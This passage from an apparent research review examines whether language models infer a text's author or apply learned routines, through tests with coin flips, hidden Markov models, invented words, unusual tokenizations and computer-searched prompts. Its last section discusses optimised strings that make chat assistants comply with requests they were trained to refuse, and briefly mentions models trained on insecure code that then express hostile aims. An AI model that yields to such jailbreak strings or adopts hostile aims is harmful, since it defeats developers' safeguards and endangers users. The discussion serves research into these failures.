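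Model size makes some difference. In Li and colleagues' tests, the next-flip predictions of the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B hardly responded to a stated bias, much like those of the base models that Gupta and colleagues tested, but Qwen3.8-27B's did respond. Larger models aren't always better at updating on evidence, though. In *BayesBench* (2026), which gives models 100 flips one at a time, small models tended to stay too close to 50%, while large ones often moved towards 0 or 100% without enough evidence.

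### Processes with a hidden state

Counting is nearly optimal for coins and Markov chains, so a harder process should distinguish the accounts better. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 pretrained language models on 75 hidden Markov models, the kind of source Xie and colleagues had used to train their small networks. The language models were apparently base versions and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each hidden Markov model had four hidden states and an alphabet of two, four or eight symbols. As the input grew to about 4,000 symbols, the language models' predictions generally, though not always, approached those of an ideal predictor given the exact process.

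The researchers compared the models with known algorithms. They thought they could rule out only Baum–Welch, which explicitly estimates the parameters of the process and predicts from them, because it does well after very few symbols, whereas the language models improve gradually. Of the three remaining algorithms, two fit a predictor to the last few symbols, and the third, a spectral method, builds its predictions from the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples. No algorithm matched the models on every process and at every length.

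This counts against the idea that a model reconstructs the source and then uses the reconstruction to predict what comes next. It is weaker evidence against a mixture, because Baum–Welch finds one best-fitting process, while a mixture averages over many and could improve slowly if its prior is broad. The spectral method also updates a summary of the hidden state with each observation, so a model that used it would track some information about the source without estimating its parameters.

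Dai and colleagues found signals in the networks' activations that affect the predictions and vary with the type of process, which suggests several routines rather than one. They also found usable information in early layers that later layers bypassed. This is a reason for caution about research such as *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), which reads a model's beliefs about a stream of evidence from its activations, because the model may not use a belief that researchers can read there.

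### Sound as text

Compression tests measure the same ability on raw recordings. Arithmetic coding stores a token to which the model assigns probability *p* in about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, so a model that predicts well also compresses well. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes that the recipient needs the model to decode the file, so strictly the model's size should count toward the compressed size.

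*Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) compared language models with PNG and FLAC, the standard lossless formats for images and sound. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) repeated the sound test on a wider range of recordings, and FLAC compressed nearly all of them more than the language models did. On 8-bit recordings of birds, a model trained on text reduced the data to about a quarter of its size, and FLAC reduced it to about a sixth. The text model compressed one set of speech recordings 1.8 times as much as FLAC did, and one set of 8-bit music slightly more. A 13-billion-parameter model did no better than a 7-billion-parameter one, and often did worse.

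Fourfold compression means 2 bits per 8-bit sample, so the text model typically gave the correct value a probability of about one in four, compared with 1 in 256 for a uniform guess. A model that had fallen back on the usual frequencies of English tokens should have barely compressed the bird recordings. But FLAC compresses them more, using simple arithmetic on the preceding samples and no information about birds, so good compression isn't evidence that the text model recognised birdsong.

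### Pretraining without authors

Another approach changes the training data. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), transformers learn to predict the output of neural cellular automata before ordinary training on language. These automata are grids of cells in which a small network updates each cell from its neighbours. The paper claims that the training on automata transfers to language modelling and leaves the model with different attention patterns.

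If so, what carries over cannot be knowledge about people, since the first stage contains none. That fits the learned-routine account well. But the training sequences come from many different automata, and a network must infer each automaton's rule from the cells so far to predict its grid. The network may therefore be learning to infer sources in general, and people would be a special case it meets later.

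### Results that would separate the accounts

The tests so far have mostly checked predictions that both accounts make. A better test would use a random sequence in which tokens recur but never with the same successor. Suppose a repeating program would continue the earlier sequence after half of these recurrences. Each failure then halves the program's weight, which is about a million times smaller after 20 failures, so an exact mixture would soon stop predicting copies. A fixed copying routine would keep raising the probability of the old successor throughout the sequence. Real induction heads may fall in between, because some evidence suggests that they adapt when a token has had several successors.

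The logistic map allows a similar test. Without noise, the series soon settles between about 0.095 and 0.975. A researcher could insert 0.05, which is outside that range. The equation gives 0.19 as the next value, while copying from the closest earlier point gives about 0.34. An answer near 0.19 would rule out copying, but the model could also have extended a straight line through the lowest points, which gives nearly the same number.

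The strongest evidence about base models is currently that they ignored the sentence about the coin, and it favours routines. Gupta and colleagues found little improvement with size in the Pythia base models, which go up to 12 billion parameters. Qwen3.8-27B's response might come from its size or from its post-training, and the same test on a much larger base model would show which. If that model gave a stated bias about as much weight as the matching number of flips, it would be combining words and data into one estimate of the source, which counting and copying alone can't do.

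## Mixed genres, invented words and unusual token splits

Researchers can make a prompt that no human would write by changing one thing about ordinary text, such as which tasks it mixes, which words it uses or how it splits into tokens. Most of the prompt stays familiar, so a change in the model's output has fewer possible causes than it would with a page of random tokens.

### Several tasks in one prompt

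Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave models worked examples of several tasks in random order. One prompt contained two-digit sums with answers written in digits, English, French or Spanish, 20 examples of each, and ended with "91 + 83 →". Someone might write a list of sums with answers in any one of these forms, but hardly anyone would shuffle all four lists together.

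The researchers tested a post-trained version of GPT-3.5 and what appear to be the base models of Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B. On one such prompt, Llama-3 gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%, leaving 2% for everything else. Llama-3 gave most weight to digits and Qwen to English words, while GPT-3.5 had no strong favourite.

To check whether such a split matches a posterior, we need to know the posterior. If every prompt comes from a single task, we can apply Bayes' rule to tasks instead of authors. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) proves that, in this case, the evidence for a wrong task relative to the right one shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate.

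No single task fits every example in a shuffled list, but we can still calculate each task's weight. Suppose there are two tasks, and a source doing one gives the other's answer by mistake one time in a thousand. Each example then favours its own task by about 1,000 to one. If 11 of 20 examples come from the first task and 9 from the second, the first task's lead of two examples makes the odds in its favour about a million to one. With ten of each, the evidence cancels and the posterior equals the prior. The posterior should therefore jump from one task to the other when the majority changes.

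*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) makes a similar point about coins. If the prior over a coin's bias is smooth with a single peak (specifically, log-concave), no series of flips can produce a posterior with two peaks.

The shuffled sums can't test this, because each task had the same number of examples. Llama-3's uneven split might just reflect its prior. Xiong and colleagues' other experiments are more informative because they varied the proportion of examples from each task.

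In one experiment, researchers trained a small GPT-2 network from scratch on eight tasks, each requiring it to output the character at a certain position in an eight-character string. Each training prompt contained examples of only one task, but the test prompts mixed examples of two. The probability the network gave to each task's answer roughly followed that task's share of the examples, without the jump that a posterior over single tasks would make.

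Another experiment used Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and six arithmetic tasks. In one version, 30 of the 60 examples in the prompt came from one task and six from each of the others. The outputs of the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models stayed fairly close to those proportions. A Bayesian choosing among single tasks should have been nearly certain of the most common task, which had 24 more examples than any other.

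Transformers can follow the exact posterior when prompts resemble their training data. Raventós and colleagues' networks did so with few tasks, and *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) also reports this. Xiong and colleagues' small network departed from the posterior on prompts that no training source would produce.

A defender of the mixture picture could add a source that switches between tasks at random. If every switching rate were equally likely at first, this source's predictions would be close to the observed proportions, as in the rule for coin flips. But the small network was never trained on such a source, so it would have had to generalise beyond its training sources, as Raventós and colleagues' regression networks did.

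A learned routine could produce the same split. Xiong and colleagues prove that a seven-layer transformer can check which task each example fits, average the results and weight the possible answers accordingly. Their proof doesn't show that training finds this solution, but they found that the vector representing a mixed prompt in Llama-3 8B lay between the vectors for the separate tasks. Inserting a weighted average of those vectors produced a mixture of answers, though with more irrelevant output.

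### Choosing, averaging and combining

Suppose a prompt alternates between paragraphs by a restaurant critic and paragraphs by a chess columnist, and we sample fifty continuations. A model that chooses one author might continue as the critic in all fifty. If it averages the two, some samples will read like the critic and others like the columnist. If it combines them, a single sample might be a restaurant review written in chess terms.

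A mixture of authors can choose one author or average over them. Drawing a continuation from the mixture is equivalent to picking an author according to the posterior and continuing as that author, so each continuation has a single author even when the mixture is evenly divided. Xiong and colleagues saw something similar in the models they tested, which tended to settle on a single task after the first token of an answer. A Bayesian would also settle on one task, because a person who writes sums in digits would not have begun an answer with "cent", the first word of the French for 174.

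Combining genres is harder for a mixture. Suppose the critic uses "turbot" at a suitable point with probability 10<sup>−4</sup> and "castles" with probability 10<sup>−8</sup>, and the columnist's probabilities are the reverse. Each of them uses both words in the right places with probability 10<sup>−12</sup>, so any weighted average of the two is also 10<sup>−12</sup>. A critic who plays chess might use each word with probability 10<sup>−4</sup>, which makes the pair 10,000 times as likely.

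The mixture can therefore produce this blend at a reasonable rate only if it already includes such a person. A network that has learned style and subject separately could construct such a person by combining the two. Xiong and colleagues mention a small example of combining, in which a model given examples of addition and examples of translation could also produce the sum in another language, which is not part of either task alone.

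### Honest reviewers of films that don't exist

A forum post, *You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating*, uses another combination to argue against the simulator picture. The writer asked ChatGPT, a post-trained model, to review imaginary films in the voices of fictional characters known for their honesty. An honest character should admit to never having heard of the film, but the reviews described the films anyway.

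The post attributes this to what people write online. People who haven't seen a film mostly don't comment on it, and few people ask about films that don't exist. Web text therefore contains many opinions about films and few admissions of ignorance, so a model that predicts web text will produce an opinion.

In the replies, several readers defended the simulator picture. Someone writing a review by Spock, the logical officer from *Star Trek*, will assume that Spock has watched the film. Because Spock is already fictional, the film can be real in his world. Another reader suggested that ChatGPT simulates a skewed sample of people, namely those who have an answer.

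This example is consistent with the picture of a language model as a mixture of human authors, because nearly everyone who writes a film review has seen the film. The most likely author here is someone writing a Spock pastiche, who is free to make up a plot. The example does refute the cruder assumption that text about an honest character must be true.

This defence seems too easy, though, because the same readers could have said that the model was simulating an honest Spock if the review had included an admission of ignorance. One of them conceded that such reframing is possible in essentially all cases.

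A base model would allow a better test, because developers can train a chat product to admit ignorance or to play along. As the post notes, people do tell each other in conversation that they haven't seen a film. So a model that infers the situation should admit ignorance more often when an invented title comes up in a chat between friends than when it heads a review. A model that simply elaborates on any title would do so in both cases.

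### Passages made of invented words

Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" is full of invented words, so a human could easily write a prompt with a few of them. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most or all of the content words in English passages with random pronounceable strings, but kept the word order, the grammatical words and endings such as "-ing" and "-ed". For example, "He dragged a second chair" became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". They then asked models to translate the passages back into ordinary English.

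When models were also given the surrounding paragraph, which was in nonsense too, they could translate that sentence as "He dragged a spare chair". Given a nonsense version of a passage about American law, Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the rule that federal law overrides state law and the example of a state that passed its own law on product labels. It guessed that the labels were for cigarettes, but the original was about hearing aids.

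Memorization can't explain every success. The researchers tested Gemini on one sports story the day it appeared, and it recovered a footballer's 88 receptions for 884 yards and his one-year, $12 million deal, though it named the wrong teams. The altered passage still contained the numbers, which were probably a strong clue to the sport.

Another example is better evidence that the model worked out a situation behind the whole text. Someone on Reddit had asked whether a kind of Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3, a post-trained model, translated the nonsense version as a question about the flavouring MSG in the United States. When the researchers put the word "Netherlands" back into the passage, the food in the new translation was Dutch smoked beef from a supermarket, and the writer had searched for answers in English and Dutch. Decoding each word separately would not easily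 change so many details at once. But this is only one example, and the model needed to infer the topic and country more than anything about the writer.

Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, tested the ability more systematically, mainly with GPT-5.1, which is also post-trained. They scored the similarity in meaning between each translation and the original, with 1 for identical texts. On 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction, the translations scored 0.59 on average. Their average similarity to a different, randomly chosen passage of the same genre was 0.43, so the translations captured more than the genre.

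An excerpt from *Great Expectations* scored 0.99, presumably because the model had memorised the book. To measure the effect of familiarity, the researchers compared nine published passages with unpublished student essays on the same topics. The passages averaged 0.69 and the essays 0.61. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but nine pairs are too few to rule out a real effect.

Replacing every content word with "BLANK" did not make translations worse on average, even though it removed the clues from repeated words. The sounds of the invented words probably contribute little either, since *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) reports that models show little of the sensitivity to word form that guides people's guesses about invented words. Most of the information must come from grammar, the remaining ordinary words and general knowledge.

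The prompt explained that someone had replaced English words in the passages with nonsense, so the models had to undo a known procedure rather than guess what kind of source produces such text.

Lupyan and Yang say in a footnote that base models can't do this, post-trained models without reasoning do badly, and only models that reason before answering succeed. But a base model that fails to translate the passage may still get something from it. It may continue with more nonsense instead of translating, just as it may follow a quiz question with another instead of an answer.

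Reading that continuation would be a better test. In the legal passage, "phlaint" stands for "law". A base model that has identified the topic should use "phlaint" for things that states pass and courts enforce, while one that has only learned that "phlaint" is a noun should use it wherever a noun fits. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) comes close to this test by asking models to write a 20-sentence story in English with invented content words, but its prompt also explains the rules of the language.

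Lupyan and Yang don't know whether a model first identifies the genre and topic and then works out the words, or starts with small grammatical patterns and builds up. Identifying the genre and topic first would be a form of source inference, while building up from grammatical patterns could rely on learned routines that never represent a source.

### The same text in different tokens

A researcher can make a prompt strange without changing its letters, by splitting it into unusual tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes (one for each English letter) and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair into a new vocabulary entry. The tokenizer splits new text by applying those merges in the same order, and the result is called the canonical tokenization.

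The smaller pieces stay in the vocabulary, which makes other splits possible. A five-letter word can be cut in four places, so it has up to 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16, splits. A hundred such words together have up to 16<sup>100</sup> splits, which is more than 10<sup>120</sup>.

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three post-trained models text in such non-canonical tokenizations. Their random method split the usual tokens into smaller ones, with every possible split equally likely. They also tried one token per character. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score about 25%.

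| Post-trained model | Usual split | Random split | One character per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.7 | 68.0 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 59.5 | 43.2 | 30.4 |

Under random splits, Qwen lost 3.7 points, Llama 11.6 and OLMo 16.3. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen kept an average of 93.4% of its usual score, Llama 87.7% and OLMo 73.1%. When each character was a separate token, OLMo did little better than guessing on MMLU. Qwen still answered most of the questions correctly, although its training had used the usual splits.

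Some unfamiliar splits even helped. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000, 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right instead, the way people place commas, Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. This result counts against the idea that a model falls back to average token frequencies whenever its input is unfamiliar.

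Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, found a mechanism that explains much of this. When text is split into single characters, the internal states of post-trained models come to represent the usual whole-word tokens. In Gemma-2-9B, the researchers could recover about 96% of those tokens. When they removed the directions that represented the recovered words, starting from early layers, the model answered far fewer questions correctly. Blocking attention between letters of the same word in the early layers also reduced recovery and accuracy.

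Word recovery is a good example of a learned routine, since it can assemble "guests" from six letters without inferring who wrote them. But it doesn't explain all the differences between models. Qwen2.5-7B lost only 2 to 9 points on the four tests, even though the researchers could recover only about half of its tokens.

### Imagined misspellings in base models

Base models respond differently to the same change. Zheng and colleagues gave the base versions of OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 requests split into single-character tokens, with the labels "Question:" and "Answer:". At best, 32% of the words in the output were among the 10,000 most common English words. One request came from someone who liked entertaining at home and wanted a recipe. The base model's reply was relevant but badly misspelled, with phrases like "haviin gauests at your hoome", and it soon began to repeat itself. The request contained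 no spelling mistakes.

Two further tests help explain why. When the researchers asked the models to repeat a word given in single characters and correct any typos, the Llama-3.1 base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the post-trained version 92.0%, so both could evidently recognise the words. The researchers also asked the models which of two words was misspelled. One was misspelled but given in its usual tokens, and the other was spelled correctly but given in single characters. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the post-trained one 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

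Zheng and colleagues conclude that base and post-trained models both treat unusual token splits as if they were misspellings. Base models continue the text with misspellings of their own, while post-trained models have learned to reply fluently whatever the request looks like.

This is the most direct support so far for the nearest-author prediction. Nobody's text reaches the model as a string of single-letter tokens, but the base model continues such a string roughly as a bad speller would. It also shows that we have to apply the mixture to tokens, even though authors choose only words. A tokenizer tends to break a misspelled word into more pieces because the misspelling is too rare to have its own vocabulary entry. In ordinary training text, short tokens are therefore evidence of bad spelling.

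That evidence adds up quickly. Suppose single letters make up 1% of a careful writer's tokens and 5% of a careless writer's. If we treat each token as independent, then after 20 single-letter tokens in a row the odds favour the careless writer by 5<sup>20</sup>, or about 95 trillion, to one. The careless writer still fits badly, because real misspelled text would hardly ever contain such a run.

But the output doesn't look much like a careless person's writing. People who spell badly write "recieve" or "definately", but they seldom double letters at random or get stuck on a phrase. The output might be closer to text from a scanner or a faulty keyboard, which would make it a case of the text-process prediction.

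Or the base model may not be imitating anyone. Perhaps short tokens in the prompt make it predict more short tokens, and its training data rarely split common words that way. Its errors would then come from using a routine in conditions it wasn't trained for. Researchers could test this by comparing the errors with human misspellings, and with the model's output after a prompt that a person misspelled.

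The misspelling test also needs a control, such as the base model's score when both words have their usual tokens. A base model that couldn't follow the question would score about 50% too.

Zheng and colleagues also studied how post-training removes the problem. After they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama base model on pairs of instructions and replies, 79% of its words passed the spelling check. The figure was 7% when the training data had no markers between instruction and reply, and 18% when the markers were placed in the middle of a single reply. The model apparently had to learn that the marker introduces a different speaker, much as a separator between packed documents marks a change of source.

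The author mixture can explain this, because the spelling in a request is weak evidence of how the person answering it spells. But the same reasoning should have helped the base models, since their prompts also labelled the question and the answer, and people on the web often answer badly spelled questions in good English. Either the base models treated both parts as the work of one writer, as in a textbook exercise, or the style of the prompt affected the answer without any inference about its author.

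Other languages could help separate these explanations. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026), which tested post-trained models, notes that the usual tokens in some languages are already almost as short as possible. Short tokens should therefore be much weaker evidence of bad spelling in those languages. If base models infer a careless writer from short tokens, they should write those languages without the strange misspellings.

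## Prompts found by computer search

In the experiments with invented words and unusual token splits, researchers altered text that a person had written. A search algorithm can instead choose the whole prompt, replacing one token at a time and keeping the replacements that make a target output more probable, such as a particular sentence or the right answers to a set of questions. The search does not reward grammar or sense, so half a word or a stray bracket stays in the prompt if it helps.

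The formula implies that a mixture of human authors could respond to such a string in a precise way. Suppose that one author in a million writes about soil, and that the search finds ten tokens that are each ten times as common in her writing as in anyone else's. If each token counts as independent evidence, together they favour her by ten billion to one, which leaves odds of 10,000 to one that she is the author. The tokens don't have to form a sentence. The existence of effective nonsense therefore doesn't refute the author mixture. The relevant evidence is which tokens the search finds and how the model uses them.

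These prompts are also a biased sample. The search keeps only strings that produce the target, so we can't infer from them what a model does after a typical unreadable string.

### Evil twins

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024) took 100 ordinary requests and searched for unreadable prompts with the same effect, which they call evil twins. Their main tests used Vicuna-7B, a post-trained model. For each request, they sampled 100 replies and searched for the prompt that made those replies most probable. They measured the difference between a request and its twin by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average logarithm of how many times more probable a reply is after the request than after the twin.

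For comparison, GPT-4 read the 100 replies and guessed a prompt that could have produced them. One of the requests was "Name two ways to aerate soil." GPT-4's guess, a question about how to aerate soil in a garden, had a divergence of 19.4, compared with 3.7 for the evil twin. A typical reply was therefore about 270 million times less probable after GPT-4's guess than after the original request, but only about 40 times less probable after the twin.

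The twin looks garbled, but it contains "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two". GPT-4's guess had left the number out.

When the search started from GPT-4's guess, it found a closer match than the guess for about 92 of the 100 requests, compared with about 54 when it started from arbitrary tokens. Excluding tokens that don't occur in English text, about 15,000 of the tokenizer's 32,000, made no significant difference, so the exotic symbols are not essential. Pushing the search towards fluent prompts made the match worse for about 70% of the requests, so fluency isn't essential either.

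Melamed and colleagues then gave the Vicuna twins to other post-trained models and had GPT-4 rate the replies. Vicuna-7B, the model used in the search, earned the top rating for 71 of the 100 twins, Gemini Pro for 75, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. Some other models did about as well as Vicuna-7B, so the twins can't depend entirely on quirks of one network. But these searches started from a readable guess, so a model that can read through typing errors could answer many of the twins from the words left over from that guess.

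Another transfer test avoided that problem. It used Pythia base models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and each search started from arbitrary tokens. Twins found on larger models worked very well on smaller ones, but transfer in the other direction was weaker. All the Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order, though, so this is evidence of transfer between sizes, not between models with different training.

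### Five tokens that retrieve facts

A prompt found by computer search can work better than one written by a human. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) tested two OPT base models on completing facts, such as which continent an island belongs to. The human prompts were templates like "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]". The search used up to 1,000 known facts per relation to find five-token templates.

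A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, before processing it. A second search adjusted these vectors directly, so the prompts it found don't correspond to any text.

| Type of prompt | Accuracy, OPT-350m | Accuracy, OPT-1.3b | Perplexity, OPT-350m | Perplexity, OPT-1.3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 29.5% | 28.8% | 600 | 400 |
| Searched tokens | 43.4% | 46.1% | 40,900 | 30,300 |
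| Searched vectors | 54.9% | 58.0% | – | – |

Guessing at random among OPT's 50,265 tokens would give a perplexity of 50,265, so the smaller model could hardly predict the searched prompts. Yet it retrieved more facts with them than with ordinary sentences. It retrieved the most with the vectors, which no author could have written because they aren't text.

The search method helps explain this result. The search had 1,000 facts from which to pick up which answers are common, and one template it found for continents contained the word "Antarctica". The scoring may also have favoured terse prompts. An answer counted as right only if it was the model's most probable completion, and a sentence can reasonably continue with "the" or an adjective before the answer. A fairer comparison would include terse prompts written by people, such as the island's name followed by "continent:".

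Searched and human prompts also activated different parts of the network. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 between prompts of different types. Prompts of the same type also had more similar tokens, which explains part of that gap.

Kervadec and colleagues then picked out the units most typical of each type and checked which vocabulary entries activated them most strongly in Wikipedia text. In the smaller model, the units typical of human prompts responded to words like "why", "noticed" and "really", while those typical of searched tokens responded to many programming terms, such as "iterator" and "filename".

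This could support the text-process prediction, because the model may be treating the string as a line of code or data. But only four units in each model met the criteria for searched tokens, and in the larger model these units responded to many more ordinary words.

The same search on three untrained copies of the larger model almost always produced token prompts with 0% accuracy. So the method can't get the right answers from just any network. The prompts depend on something the model learned in training, even though it almost certainly never saw strings like them.

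### Keywords, fillers and the last token

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, analyzed searched prompts to find out what each token contributes. They studied five base models, mainly Pythia-6.9B, and one post-trained model. They had each model continue sentence openings from Wikipedia, then searched for ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuations, each about eight tokens long. They kept only the successful prompts, which left 208 for Pythia-6.9B.

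One of these prompts includes the tokens "throne" and "Somerset" and ends with "where". The model continues with "he was arrested and imprisoned in the Tower of London." "Throne" and "Somerset" suggest English royal history, and "where" leads naturally into a new clause.

The other prompts show a similar pattern. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete at least one token from 73% of them without changing the continuation, and those prompts lost 2.6 tokens on average. But they could almost never delete the last token. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occur in The Pile, Pythia's training data, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first token is about as common there as pairs in natural text.

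The researchers then tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. About three-quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Tokens had 303 substitutes on average, but the median was 15, because some tokens are filler and others are keywords. Hundreds of unrelated tokens can replace a filler token, but removing it changes the continuation. Keywords have a few related substitutes, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".

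Changing a keyword in a prompt can change the output to match. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one prompt changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". But only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation. In those cases, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word in the continuation than to the old one 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the token it replaced.

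The order of the tokens in these prompts also matters. Shuffling all the tokens lowered the similarity between the new continuation and the original to 0.03, on a scale where 1 means identical. Keeping the last token in place raised it only to 0.06. One possible reason is that shuffling separates fragments that belong together, such as two halves of a word.

Natural prompts behave in much the same way. On average, the researchers could delete 24 of the 39 tokens in the original Wikipedia text without changing the continuation, and what remained often read like a telegram. The last token mattered even more than in the searched prompts, and shuffling was just as destructive. The model therefore seems to process both kinds of prompt with similar operations, even though they produce different activations in the OPT models.

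Melamed and colleagues, by contrast, had doubted that the model ignores the odd-looking parts, because replacing single tokens with a special "unknown" token generally changed the output more for the twins than for the original requests. The two results are compatible, since a filler token may have hundreds of substitutes that don't include "unknown". Each token also matters more in a prompt found by search, because the search has to fit everything into a few tokens, while natural language is redundant.

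They also found that Pythia's twins are much less sensitive to word order than natural prompts. Rakotonirina and colleagues couldn't have seen this difference, because they compared each new continuation with one exact sentence, and shuffling the words left almost no similarity for either kind of prompt.

### Scrambled text that other models can read

If keywords account for most of a prompt's effect, the same words in random order should have nearly the same effect. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make this comparison in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They shuffled the words of a text and inserted exclamation marks. A search then changed the tokens until two post-trained models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, gave a high probability to the original text when asked to reconstruct it. They then asked other models plain-English questions about the resulting strings.

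One test used facts about things that don't exist, so the models couldn't answer from memory. The other used 100 easy maths problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from post-trained models that weren't used in the search.

| Model | Facts: original | Facts: shuffled | Facts: searched | Maths: original | Maths: shuffled | Maths: searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 29 | 63 | 58 | 18 | 50 |
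| Llama-3-70B | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |
| Average of five models | 98 | 54 | 80 | 88 | 27 | 54 |

The shuffled words were enough to answer more than half of the factual questions, so some transfer between models needs no special explanation. Any model that knows English can match "GoldMine" and "20%" to a question about a share price. But the search added about 26 points in each test, and the original words can't explain that gain, because the shuffled text already contained them.

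Better order may explain some of the gain. In one problem, a girl collects 7 starfish with 5 arms each and a seastar with 14 arms. The searched version keeps the three numbers in that order, which a random shuffle would do only one time in six. This is a single example, but the search would naturally keep such an arrangement because that order helps a model reconstruct the text.

Duan and colleagues report that the search did significantly worse when they excluded the original words from both the starting string and the possible replacements.

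They also tested base models on the maths problems, with eight worked examples in plain English before each one. Mistral-7B solved 38% of the versions found by search and 71% of the originals, and Llama-3-8B solved 42% and 87%. So the ability to use such strings doesn't come only from post-training.

In the post-trained Llama-3-8B, deleting a word from the original text usually changed the model's final state more than deleting one of the surrounding fragments. The state for the scrambled text also moved closer to the state for the original as the model read the question. Duan and colleagues think the question helps the model put the keywords in order. That is plausible, but the same question follows both texts, which would probably make the two states more alike anyway.

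Fine-tuning can also make models better at interpreting these strings. After fine-tuning on searched versions of maths problems, four models solved an average of 32% of new searched versions, compared with 21% after fine-tuning on the original problems. The search evidently leaves regularities in its output. With enough searched prompts in its training data, a model could learn the search algorithm as another process that produces text, like the software that writes server logs.

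### Irrelevant prompts that a person could have written

A search can also produce readable prompts. In *Spurious Prompts* (2026), Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues had a language model write instructions unrelated to the task. They kept the five with the best scores and had the model write variations on them, for three rounds. A filter rejected words related to the task, so a prompt for maths problems couldn't mention numbers or calculation. The surviving prompts set a tone, a ritual or a persona. The four models tested had 0.8 to 27 billion parameters and were apparently all post-trained.

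With these irrelevant prompts, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% with prompts that another program had tuned to each task and 60.1% with the best general-purpose prompt. The three smaller models did slightly worse with the irrelevant prompts than with the best alternative.

The personas probably contributed little to Qwen's gain. The model solved 47% to 83% of a set of grade-school maths problems with the general-purpose prompts, but 92% with an irrelevant prompt. It could evidently do the maths, so the general-purpose prompts may have lowered its score by affecting the form or length of its answers. The personas also seem to have mattered little on a set of hard science questions, where gibberish with just enough English to specify the answer format scored 55.2% and the readable irrelevant prompts scored 54.4%.

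Meaning mattered more when the researchers wanted a particular answer. Readable prompts about coming first made the same model choose option A on 99.7% of the science questions. A direct order to choose the first answer worked on 92.2% of them, and gibberish on only 56.7%.

The irrelevant prompts generally transferred poorly. OLMo-3-7B scored 90% on maths problems with prompts found for it. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 38% with those same prompts and 53% with prompts found for Qwen. The evil twins and the scrambled texts, which contain words from the original, transferred much better. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that transfer depends largely on words whose meaning is relevant to the task.

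### Faults in the simulator

Optimised strings can also make chat assistants comply with requests that their developers trained them to refuse. This is hard to reconcile with *the persona selection model*, which explains a chat product's replies mainly by the character of its Assistant, because a string of word fragments gives a principled character no reason to comply.

Marks and colleagues agree that the string probably doesn't make the model expect a more compliant Assistant. They believe it exploits faults in the network that make it simulate the same character badly, as if someone had changed a character's behaviour by getting the author drunk. On this account, the fault only has to affect the start of the reply, because if the first words sound like agreement, the model infers that the Assistant is agreeing and continues accordingly.

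This defence fails if the model is literally a mixture of authors, because a model that only weighs authors by Bayes' rule has no separate machinery to go wrong. Accepting the defence means accepting that some outputs depend on how the network is built and not on any guess about who is speaking.

The label "fault" could be used to excuse any output that doesn't suit the character. Marks and colleagues discuss a similar problem with strange mistakes, such as the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. They count a mistake against their view only if the text serves some purpose other than portraying the character as well as the model can, as when a novelist hides a coded message in the dialogue. Mistakes due to limited ability don't count. But almost any odd output could be due to limited ability, so the account needs an independent way to recognise a fault.

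Side effects could help show whether a string changes the character the model portrays or only disrupts one answer. Suppose a search finds a string that makes an assistant name Sydney as the capital of Australia. If the string made the model portray a careless or dishonest character, the assistant should also become less reliable on chemistry and less honest about a friend's essay. If it only disrupted one answer, the rest of the conversation should be normal. The persona account uses this kind of spillover to explain why models trained to write insecure code also begin to express hostile aims.

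The wrong answer is itself evidence about the Assistant, so the test needs a control conversation in which a researcher inserts the same answer without using the string. If the character changed more with the string than in the control, that would count against the defence. The result would be informative only if supporters of the defence agreed beforehand not to explain the broader change as a broader fault.

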